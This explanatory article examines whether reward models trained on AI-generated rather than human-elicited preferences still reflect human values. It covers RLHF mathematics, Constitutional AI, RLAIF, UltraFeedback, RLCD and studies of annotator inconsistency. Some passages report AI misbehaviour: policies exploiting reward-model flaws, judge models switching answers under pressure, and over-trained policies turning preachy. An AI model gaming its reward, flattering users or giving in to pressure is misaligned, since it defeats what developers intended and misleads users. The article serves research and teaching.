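# Can reward models trained on generated rather than elicited preferences still encode human values?

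## What are reward models and generated preferences?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an answer a numerical score, meant to predict how much people would prefer that answer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these scores late in training, when the aim shifts from fluent text to text that people find helpful and safe. Because nobody knows how to write a formula for those qualities, developers collect comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and the reward model learns to predict such choices. The full procedure, from the comparisons to the retrained language model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

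Much of the feedback used to train reward models no longer comes from humans. Developers ask another language model which answer is better, build pairs in which they already know the better answer, or generate extra pairs from a small set of human-labelled ones. The resulting reward model still outputs a score that developers use as a stand-in for what people want. How well the score serves that purpose depends on how it is produced and on what "human values" means.

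### How comparisons become scores

In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives a simple comparison. The prompt is a request for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other trails off into "it's basically just physics". An annotator picks the first, and the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form one training example.

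The reward model starts as an ordinary language model, called its base model. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that has a single output. In the simplest version that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the network turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of numbers (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B). The new layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is the score, r(x, y).

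Annotators supply choices, though, not scores, so training needs an assumption that links the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ a function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Training then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of this loss, where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one:

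$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the scattering answer currently scores 1 point above its rival. The annotator chose it, so the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the vague answer, the loss would be −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training changes the score gap in proportion to the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't occur. That probability is 0.27 if the label agrees with the scores and 0.73 if it contradicts them. The less probable a label was under the model, the more it changes the gap, whether or not the label is correct.

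The Bradley–Terry model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every answer's score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own. The model also assumes that each answer has one fixed strength. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit all three preferences. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that preferences on complicated matters can be circular in this way, and that they also shift with context and framing. In *Lecture 2* Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", which seems about right.

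### How scores steer a policy

The policy is the language model that a developer trains or selects to score well on the reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes using the score to choose fine-tuning examples, to train the policy, and to rank candidate answers when someone uses the finished system. One form of ranking is best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the top one.

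Reinforcement learning does change them. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely next time. Left to itself this process finds the flaws in the reward model and exploits them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage:

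$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The term D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. Liu and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). When β is 1, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two answers by e, about 2.7. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between them, so a reward model that ranks two answers correctly can still shift the policy's probabilities much too far.

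Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. This method makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption and needs the same kind of data.

### Elicited and generated preferences

A comparison consists of a prompt, two answers and a label, each of which can come from a different source. Loose use of the term "synthetic preference data" tends to obscure which parts a model generated. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, someone asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers "Jacob Zuma"; GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The person prefers GPT-4's answer. Models wrote both answers, but the preference is elicited because a person chose between them. Votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena),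 a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, are also elicited preferences. The label is only relative, and Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter, that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown.

A preference is generated when no person judged the pair of answers. The simplest way to generate one is to replace the human annotator with a judge, a language model that a developer prompts to pick the better of two answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI does this with written principles in the prompt. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that took 155,577 comparisons from Arena users, kept every prompt and answer, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label the same pairs again. Any difference between reward models trained in the same way on the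 two full sets must come from the labels.

A developer can also set the label by how the pair is constructed. In mathematics, the developer can use a program to check the final answers and label the solution with the right answer as better than one with a wrong answer. Lambert describes a version for instructions. The developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without the condition on the letter. The developer pairs both poems with the full prompt and marks the one written to the condition as chosen, without anyone having to read either. The label indicates which poem follows the instruction, but not which one a reader would like better.

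The remaining kind of generated preference extends human labels to new pairs. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) start from 1,000 human-labelled seed comparisons. They take the vector of numbers that a language model uses to represent each answer, compress it, add a little random noise and expand it again. Each noisy copy keeps the label, preferred or rejected, of the original answer. The labels on the new pairs therefore come from a person, but the pairs exist only as vectors, so nobody can read them to confirm the labels.

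Real datasets mix these sources. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses human-verified labels to guide a language model that labels many more pairs. The distinction between elicited and generated preferences therefore applies to individual comparisons, and a language model's label still counts as generated even if people were involved earlier in the process.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses g(y₁, y₂ | x) for the probability that a human evaluator prefers y₁ to y₂ given the prompt x, and g̃ ("g-tilde") for the probability that an AI judge does. Bias is any difference between g̃ and g. The symbol g̃ can also be used for other preference generators. For the goldfish pair, g̃ is 1 because the procedure always marks the same poem as chosen.

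A reward model fits whichever preference probability produced its labels. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, while a judge picks A in 95% of its runs. The score gap that minimises the loss is the log odds, which is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 for the human labels and log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for the judge's. Both rank A first. But if the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer, training with β = 1 leaves B a 40% chance under the human labels, matching the share of people who prefer it, and only a 5% chance under the judge's. If a judge favours a feature that people do not value (Xia and colleagues mention length, position, and resemblance to the judge's own style), even the ranking can flip. More labels from the same judge make the estimate of g̃ more precise but do not bring g̃ closer to g.

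### Why developers replace human labels

Teams use generated preferences to save money and, just as importantly, time. Lambert estimates in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that a human label costs a dollar or more in 2026 and a label from a capable model less than a cent. A typical order from a data vendor takes about six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard a good part of the early batches while the instructions are being refined. Meanwhile, the policy changes. Comparisons seem to work best when the answers come from the current model or a closely related one, so a team that relies on people has to keep asking them for new labels, whereas a model judge can relabel overnight.

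Human preference data is also scarce outside the large companies. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The nearest thing is the HelpSteer series from the chipmaker Nvidia. Cost is not the only reason to use generated preferences, since human annotators disagree with one another and make mistakes. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while synthetic preference data is low-noise and high-bias. This is a practitioner's generalisation, not a measurement, and people have biases of their own. Still, the leading laboratories continue to treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests they don't consider an AI judge's labels a full substitute.

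### What "encodes human values" can mean

People who say that a reward model encodes human values may be making any of three claims, some harder to establish than others.

The most modest claim is that a reward model can predict people's choices, giving the higher score to the answer they choose in pairs it has not seen before. Testing this requires new human labels and a count of how often the model's scores agree with them. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) assembled 16,038 Arena votes from 6,120 people for this purpose.

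A stronger claim is that people judge the results to be better when the score is used to pick answers or train a policy. Good prediction does not guarantee this. Test pairs are drawn from ordinary answers, whereas best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer among many, which is more likely to be one the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues trained language models against different reward models and had users vote on the results on Arena. Among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated with worse results after training. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of models that score text about images, also reports that retraining on checked outputs of the policy improved the selection of captions while benchmark accuracy fell.

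A gap between a reward model's scores on two tasks may partly reflect different odds of guessing correctly. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, a leading reward model picked the better of two answers about 70% of the time, but no model picked the best of four more than about 49% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time with two answers and 25% with four, which accounts for much of the drop. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes reward models that do well on the benchmark and in best-of-N selection but lag when PPO trains a policy on them. These models were built on a different base model from the policy, or trained on prompts unlike the policy's own.

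The most ambitious claim is that the model's rankings match the values people hold on reflection, across different groups. Inferring this from people's choices requires further premises. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the habit of substituting preferences for values to the economic theory of revealed preference, and lists among the assumptions behind it that preferences adequately represent values. A reward model could predict every majority vote on Arena and pick answers that most users like, yet still favour replies that flatter them or rank answers against a minority's convictions.

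*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) provides some direct evidence about which groups' opinions reward models reflect. Elle had seven open reward models with high RewardBench scores rate the possible answers to questions from American opinion surveys, then converted each model's ratings into a distribution of opinion and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models broadly agreed on which groups they matched better and worse (the average rank correlation was 0.67), and the best match was with people from the American South with less formal education. The models' high RewardBench scores did not reveal this pattern. The result is evidence of whose opinions the models' ratings resemble, but not of whether those people would still hold those opinions after reflection, because survey answers are not considered judgments.

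## How well do people's recorded choices represent their values?

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on. An annotator who has to pick one of two chatbot answers may be doing the same. Developers usually judge generated preferences by how closely they match elicited ones. If the human labels are a poor record of what people value, a close match is weaker evidence that the generated preferences reflect human values, and a mismatch may come from the human labels rather than the generator.

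### Labels without preferences behind them

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the choices annotators record may not be genuine preferences. Some are what political scientists call non-attitudes. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, which suggests that many of them had no view to report. Other choices reflect a preference formed on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

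Annotators can also disagree about what the question means. One may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading consistently. Narrower questions seem to raise agreement a little. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed about 62% of the time when they gave a single overall preference, but 69% when they judged helpfulness alone and 67% when they judged safety alone.

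To see how common unstable answers are, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people whose scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot, but these counts don't show how common either is among all ratings. A score out of 100 is also harder to reproduce than a choice between two answers. Someone could score the greeting at 50 one day and 100 the next and still prefer it to a rude reply on both days.

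In their other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

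They also accept part of the usual reply, which is that unstable choices can still carry information. A person who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on that preference can be reasonable. Across many annotators, quirks that people don't share also tend to cancel out. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) provides good evidence of a shared signal. Anthropic researchers labelled about 320 comparisons that their crowdworkers had already judged, and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Yet their largest reward model, trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which it could not have learned to do from pure noise.

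A shared signal need not reflect a value, though. The same crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links, presumably because links look helpful and checking them takes time. A reward model will learn this preference as readily as a preference for clear explanations.

### The choice-blindness study

In choice-blindness experiments, psychologists secretly switch what a person chose and ask the person to explain the choice. In a 2005 experiment with photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the switches. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the same method to annotators.

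Fifty people from the recruitment site Prolific each judged 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset. After some choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked the participant to justify choosing it. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, labeled as the participant's choice. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant had chosen an answer that mentioned Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

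The 91% figure is easy to over-read. Every participant had already chosen before the switch, so the trick changed no label, and the justification page did not collect a second answer to compare with the first. The written reasons were also mixed. In 34.5% of the swaps people defended their original answer, in 21% they defended the substitute, and in 35.5% they wrote something too vague to trace to either. So people did not simply adopt whatever preference the page attributed to them, but many held their own choice loosely enough to lose track of it within seconds. Perhaps more worrying, Wu mentions in passing that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above chance.

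Wu then ran a version on fifteen language models acting as judges. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, Wu referred to the other answer as its choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine models went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When Wu left out the model's earlier reasoning and kept only the label, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that models detect the switch by matching text, but that explains only some of them, since six stayed nearly perfect without the reasoning. Open pressure changed answers far more often than misattribution did. When Wu told models that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. A judge that labels pairs in a single pass isn't exposed to that kind of pressure, but the result shows how easily the wording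 of a prompt can change a judge's stated preference.

The remaining experiment measured how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the dataset's 160,800 training comparisons, then trained reward models on the results, using DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). On 8,552 unaltered test pairs, Wu recorded pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model scores the chosen answer higher, and the reward margin, which is how much higher it scores the chosen answer on average.

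According to a fitted curve, DeBERTa's margin halved when Wu had swapped 16% of the labels, and Gemma's halved at 33%. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% swaps, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, and didn't drop to chance until 50%.

The Bradley–Terry model explains the difference. If a share g of people prefer an answer, swapping a random share s of the labels changes the apparent preference to

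$$g_s = (1-s)\,g + s\,(1-g) = \tfrac12 + (1-2s)\left(g-\tfrac12\right)$$

As long as the swap rate s is below one half, the more popular answer stays more popular, but by a smaller margin. With 20% swaps, a 73% preference appears as 64%, and the best-fitting score gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.57. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so with enough data it need not change.

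Margins can therefore shrink without losing information. If every margin halved, a developer could undo the effect on the ideal policy by halving β, the weight on staying close to the reference model. Random swaps come fairly close to this, although they shrink large margins more than small ones. Errors that cluster on close calls are worse. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, both reward models lost nearly all of their signal, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu suspects that human errors do cluster on close calls, but the evidence for this comes from the AI judges, not the people.

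Wu also used the corrupted reward models for best-of-N selection, with up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and the uncorrupted model as the gold reward model. Selection helped less as corruption rose and did not help at all at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Even then, the corrupted model's own scores for the selected answers kept rising with N, because the highest of 64 scores cannot be lower than the highest of the first 8, whatever the scores mean. The gold model was trained on the same crowdworkers' labels, so the experiment measures damage relative to those labels, not how good they were.

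### How accurate could a perfect predictor be?

Disagreement among people limits how well anything can predict their choices, and researchers often take the rate at which two annotators agree as the limit. Experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), which calls that figure "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on their labels.

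In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed by simulation that this reasoning is mistaken. They created two artificial annotators who labelled items with some randomness, and trained a simple model on the labels. The model matched the annotators better than they matched each other (0.67 against 0.58 on F1, a common accuracy measure). Two noisy annotators can disagree because either one departed from the usual answer, but a model that always gives the usual answer adds no noise of its own.

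The true ceiling takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a share m of people, at least half, prefer the more popular answer in some pair. The best predictor of a random person's label names that answer and is right with probability m. Two random people agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², since either both pick the popular answer or neither does. Writing m as ½ + d gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 + d, \qquad \text{agreement} = \tfrac12 + 2d^2$$

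If people agree on 63% of pairs overall, the average of d² must be 0.065. But accuracy depends on the average of d, which varies with how disagreement is spread over the pairs.

| Spread of disagreement | What the pairs look like | Two people agree | Best predictor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 26% unanimous, 74% split evenly | 63% | 63% |
| Uniform | Every pair split 75.5 to 24.5 | 63% | 75.5% |

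In the concentrated case the predictor is always right on the unanimous pairs and can only guess on the rest. In the uniform case it always has a favourite to back. No other arrangement falls outside this range. Since d is never more than ½, d² is never more than d/2, which gives the lower limit. The average of d also can't exceed the square root of the average of d², which gives the upper one. For any agreement rate A,

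$$A \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{2A-1}$$

Anthropic's 63% is the rate of agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, on a sample that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness. The lower limit still holds for two different groups, but the upper limit doesn't. If the crowdworkers all agreed among themselves and differed from the researchers on 37% of pairs, a model could predict the crowdworkers perfectly. The range of 63% to 75.5% applies if two crowdworkers would also agree 63% of the time. Agreement also varies a good deal between projects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an earlier project with closely supervised labellers, where researchers agreed with labellers 77% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

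For the experts who agreed on 71.4% of pairs, the formula gives a maximum accuracy between 71.4% and 82.7% for predicting one expert's choices. The model in that paper reached 65.7%, so it could have improved by anywhere from about 6 to 17 points, and the claim that its remaining errors come mostly from ambiguous pairs doesn't follow.

Narrowing the range takes at least four labels on the same pair, because the rate at which three people are unanimous depends on the same average of d². *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs, has five raters per pair and uses the average share of votes for the winning design, 74.1%, as one of its ceilings. This overstates the limit, because the winning side would get 69% of the votes on average even if all five raters flipped coins.

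The ceiling applies to predicting one unknown person's choices. A crowd's average judgment is easier to predict. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI study, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to write and rate criteria for good answers to contested questions, then scored new answers by those criteria. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, but the scores matched the crowd's average ordering on about 75% of pairs.

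### What averaging does to minority views

The calculation so far assumes that all annotators come from one population. Suppose instead that 70% of them belong to a group in which four out of five prefer answer A, and the rest to a group in which four out of five prefer B. Overall, 62% prefer A. A reward model that gives each answer one score can be right at most 62% of the time, by picking A, while a model given each person's group could be right 80% of the time. The 18-point difference comes from disagreement between the groups, which the first model can't distinguish from noise. *PAFO* (2026) trains separate reward models for different groups, motivated by the observation that a model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority's preferences.

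How much the minority loses depends partly on how a developer uses the score. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a case where 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, and warns that the trained model will simply be direct. With β at 1, the ideal policy would in fact preserve the 60–40 split, as in the earlier example, but with β at 0.1 it would give the careful answer less than 2% of the time. The losses also add up across features. If people split 60 to 40 on tone, length and formality independently, only 22% are in the majority on all three.

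Actual groups also differ, though less neatly than this. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, recorded their age, ethnicity and politics, and had them compare 28 language models in conversations of their own choosing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In Britain it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic ones. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. Still, a developer who trained on the pooled votes could not tell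 that older and younger users wanted different things.

Sorting annotators by demographic group will reveal only some of their disagreements. *HumT DumT* (2025), for example, found no significant differences by race, gender or age in preferences for human-like language in the PRISM dataset.

CoVal shows how views can be lost when people's criteria are condensed. Its full version keeps every usable criterion, including ones that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to include Islamic context, while another criterion was to leave out religious commentary. The condensed version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict, and for this question it includes neither of these. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives". Yet it matched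 the crowd's ordering just as well as the full one, 76% against 75%. Because the crowd's ordering is itself an average, agreement with it can't show which minority views are missing.

People can't choose views that are missing from the answers they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide variation in whether they preferred answers that leaned secular or traditional, and towards self-expression or security. The English answers of 21 language models covered only 41% of that range of preferences. When the researchers drew four answers from a model, as developers usually do before asking people to choose, traditional values appeared in only 15% of the sets on average. If someone wants a religious answer to a question about grief but sees only secular ones, their elicited preference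 will be an honest choice between secular answers. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%. The researchers used this method to build a dataset of 233,319 comparisons, in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

### What are annotators for?

Whether a developer should worry about this depends on why people were labelling the data. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotation that developers often mix without saying so.

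Annotators may be there to apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 InstructGPT project this way, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they screened annotators for agreement with their own labels. On this account, disagreement is error, and it does not matter whether the annotators resemble the public. Replacing annotators with a judge loses the least in this case. The designers get what they wanted if the judge applies the instructions as they would, and they can check this by labelling a sample themselves. But they might lose the questions that annotators raise. InstructGPT's annotators could ask about unclear cases in a shared chat room, while a judge will usually just pick an answer.

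Annotators may supply evidence about something the designers don't know. On a factual matter, such as whether a medication dose is correct, a capable AI judge could well beat a crowdworker, but replacing many annotators with one judge loses the independence of their errors. Coyne appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a majority of many voters is more reliable than a single voter, provided that each is right more often than not and that they err independently. A thousand labels from one judge don't meet the independence condition, because the judge can make the same systematic error in all of them. Some harms are also easier for the people they would affect to recognise. And if the question is what a community finds offensive, its members' reactions are what the developer wants to measure. A judge can only estimate those reactions from its training, and checking the estimate takes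 fresh human labels.

On Coyne's third account, annotators have authority because they are a fair sample of the people the system will affect. Their choices count even if they are wrong, much as a legislature's vote does. Coyne recommends this account for politically contested questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance or decline to answer. Few human datasets would qualify. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of Anthropic's data at one stage of the project. An AI judge could not qualify even if it predicted every person's choice correctly, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election.

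A variant called Collective Constitutional AI keeps some of this authority by having a representative group of people choose the principles that a model applies. Coyne suggests that a model applying principles might exercise authority "in some sense", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that authority comes from being a fair sample of the public. The group has authorised the principles, but nobody in it has seen or approved how the model applies them in a particular case.

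## How do language models generate comparisons, and where do human values enter?

In every method for generating preferences, people make a small number of decisions, and a model or a fixed rule turns these into thousands of labels. For example, the people who write the principles for an AI judge will never read most of the comparisons it labels. Methods differ a good deal in which decisions people make and in how much those decisions determine the labels.

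### Judges that apply written principles

Anthropic developed Constitutional AI to make a chatbot harmless without asking people which answers were harmful. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a model they had trained on human feedback to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything. They had it criticise and rewrite its own answers to hostile prompts, then fine-tuned another language model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model compared them.

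The comparison was a multiple-choice question. The feedback model received the conversation, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles drawn at random. One principle asked for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities that the model gave to (A) and (B) as the label, so a 70% probability for (A) became a label of 0.7. Rounding these labels to 0 or 1 gave much worse results.

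When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore clamped these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. As a result, no single label could train the reward model to score one response more than 0.41 above the other. This limit was the same whether the responses differed in tone or in whether they explained how to hurt someone.

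People contributed more to this system than the phrase "AI feedback" suggests. The researchers wrote the principles and the worked examples that came before each question. People also wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 hostile prompts, and a model generated the rest. Above all, the researchers kept human labels for helpfulness. Their reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 generated comparisons of harmlessness, which is why Bai and colleagues call it a "hybrid". Constitutional AI in its original form is therefore evidence about replacing human labels only for harmlessness.

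The researchers also rewrote some principles after seeing that policies trained for too long became preachy and told hostile users things like "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The new versions, meant to discourage overreaction, seemed to help. A correction like this is much slower with human labels. Anthropic had earlier asked crowdworkers to pick the less harmful answer, and they often picked one that dodged the question. When the researchers later decided that they preferred answers that engaged and explained, they would have had to collect new labels to reflect that.

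But a principle does not specify how it applies to every answer. Coyne points out that a model draws on its pretraining text to decide whether a principle applies, and that this text may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or some mixture. The researchers chose the word "wise" but left its interpretation in 182,831 cases to the model.

### Judges without a constitution

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) means training on a model's labels, with or without a constitution. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, took pairs of answers from existing human datasets, discarded the human labels, and prompted Google's PaLM 2 to pick the better answer. They used the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the label. Because the order of the answers often affects a model's choice, they repeated the prompt with the order reversed and averaged the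 results. If an answer gets 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, its label is 60%.

Human labels shaped this reward model, even though no person labelled the comparisons it was trained on. Lee and colleagues tried prompting the judge, a language model, with short and detailed instructions, with and without worked examples and written reasoning. They compared its choices with human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task, then used the prompt that produced the closest agreement. They describe training on the judge's labels as "a form of model distillation", in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's judgments.

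In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a much wider range of tasks. They collected 63,967 instructions and, for each one, drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer it. GPT-4 then scored the four answers side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received a written description of what each score meant and had to give its reasons. Each answer's overall score was the average of its four ratings, and two answers to the same instruction could form a comparison if their overall scores differed.

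People chose these four qualities, wrote the standards and decided to average the scores. Averaging is a value judgment because it lets a one-point gain in helpfulness offset a one-point loss in honesty. GPT-4 did the rest of the judging, and OpenAI had already trained it on human feedback. Some human preferences therefore reach UltraFeedback indirectly, from annotators whose labels OpenAI has not published.

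A recent successor, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), keeps the four qualities and the five-point scale but is more selective about which answers to compare. Thirty open models answer each prompt, and an ensemble of small reward models predicts how good each answer is and how uncertain that prediction is. The pipeline then picks two answers that may differ widely in quality, a judge labels them, and the ensemble learns from the label before the next batch.

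Reward models trained on the selected pairs gained 0.31 to 0.34 on RewardBench 2, starting from 0.29. Random pairs gave a gain of 0.28, and UltraFeedback's original pairs 0.30. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences under 0.02 as noise, so these improvements are modest. Selection saves more data when the pairs are used to train a policy directly, where training on about a sixth of the comparisons gave equal or better results. But choosing pairs efficiently doesn't change whose preferences the labels express, because the judge is still a language model. The researchers use it to make large experiments affordable and do not propose it as a full replacement for people.

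### Pairs built so that one answer should be better

Two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, and a weak judge can do little better than guess between them. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which someone wants to make an insulting claim about another person. Both answers from LLaMA-7B offered advice on doing it, yet the judge gave one of them a 58% chance of being better, so a reward model would learn nothing about harm from that label.

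Their method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), uses different prompts to create the difference between the two answers. It prompts a model once with a word such as "harmless" and once with "harmful" in its place, then labels the first answer as better without scoring either. In the insult example, the "harmless" prompt produced a warning that the claim was probably false and could do serious damage, while the "harmful" prompt produced encouragement.

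The human contribution is 16 pairs of phrases for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and three for story outlines. Yang and colleagues made the two phrases in each pair as similar as they could, because any unintended difference between the prompts might show up in the answers, and the reward model would learn that too. For example, if the request for a harmless answer were polite and the request for a harmful one were curt, the model could learn to reward politeness.

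*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) objects that the label can still be wrong, because the model may misinterpret the prompt or happen to write a good answer when asked for a bad one. The paper's method has the model score both answers afterwards, which brings back the judging step that RLCD was meant to avoid.

Developers can also create a contrast with two models of different strength. Zhong and colleagues describe a 2023 method that ranked answers by the size of the model that wrote them and the number of worked examples in its prompt. Some current open pipelines use a simpler version. According to Melikidze and colleagues, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, both from 2025, paired answers from a large and a small model of the same family and labelled the large model's answer as better, whereas the developers of Tulu 3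 and Olmo 2 used answers scored by a judge, much as in UltraFeedback. With the simpler method, no person or model compares the two answers. The only human judgment is that the larger model's answers are generally preferable, and the labels apply it to every prompt.

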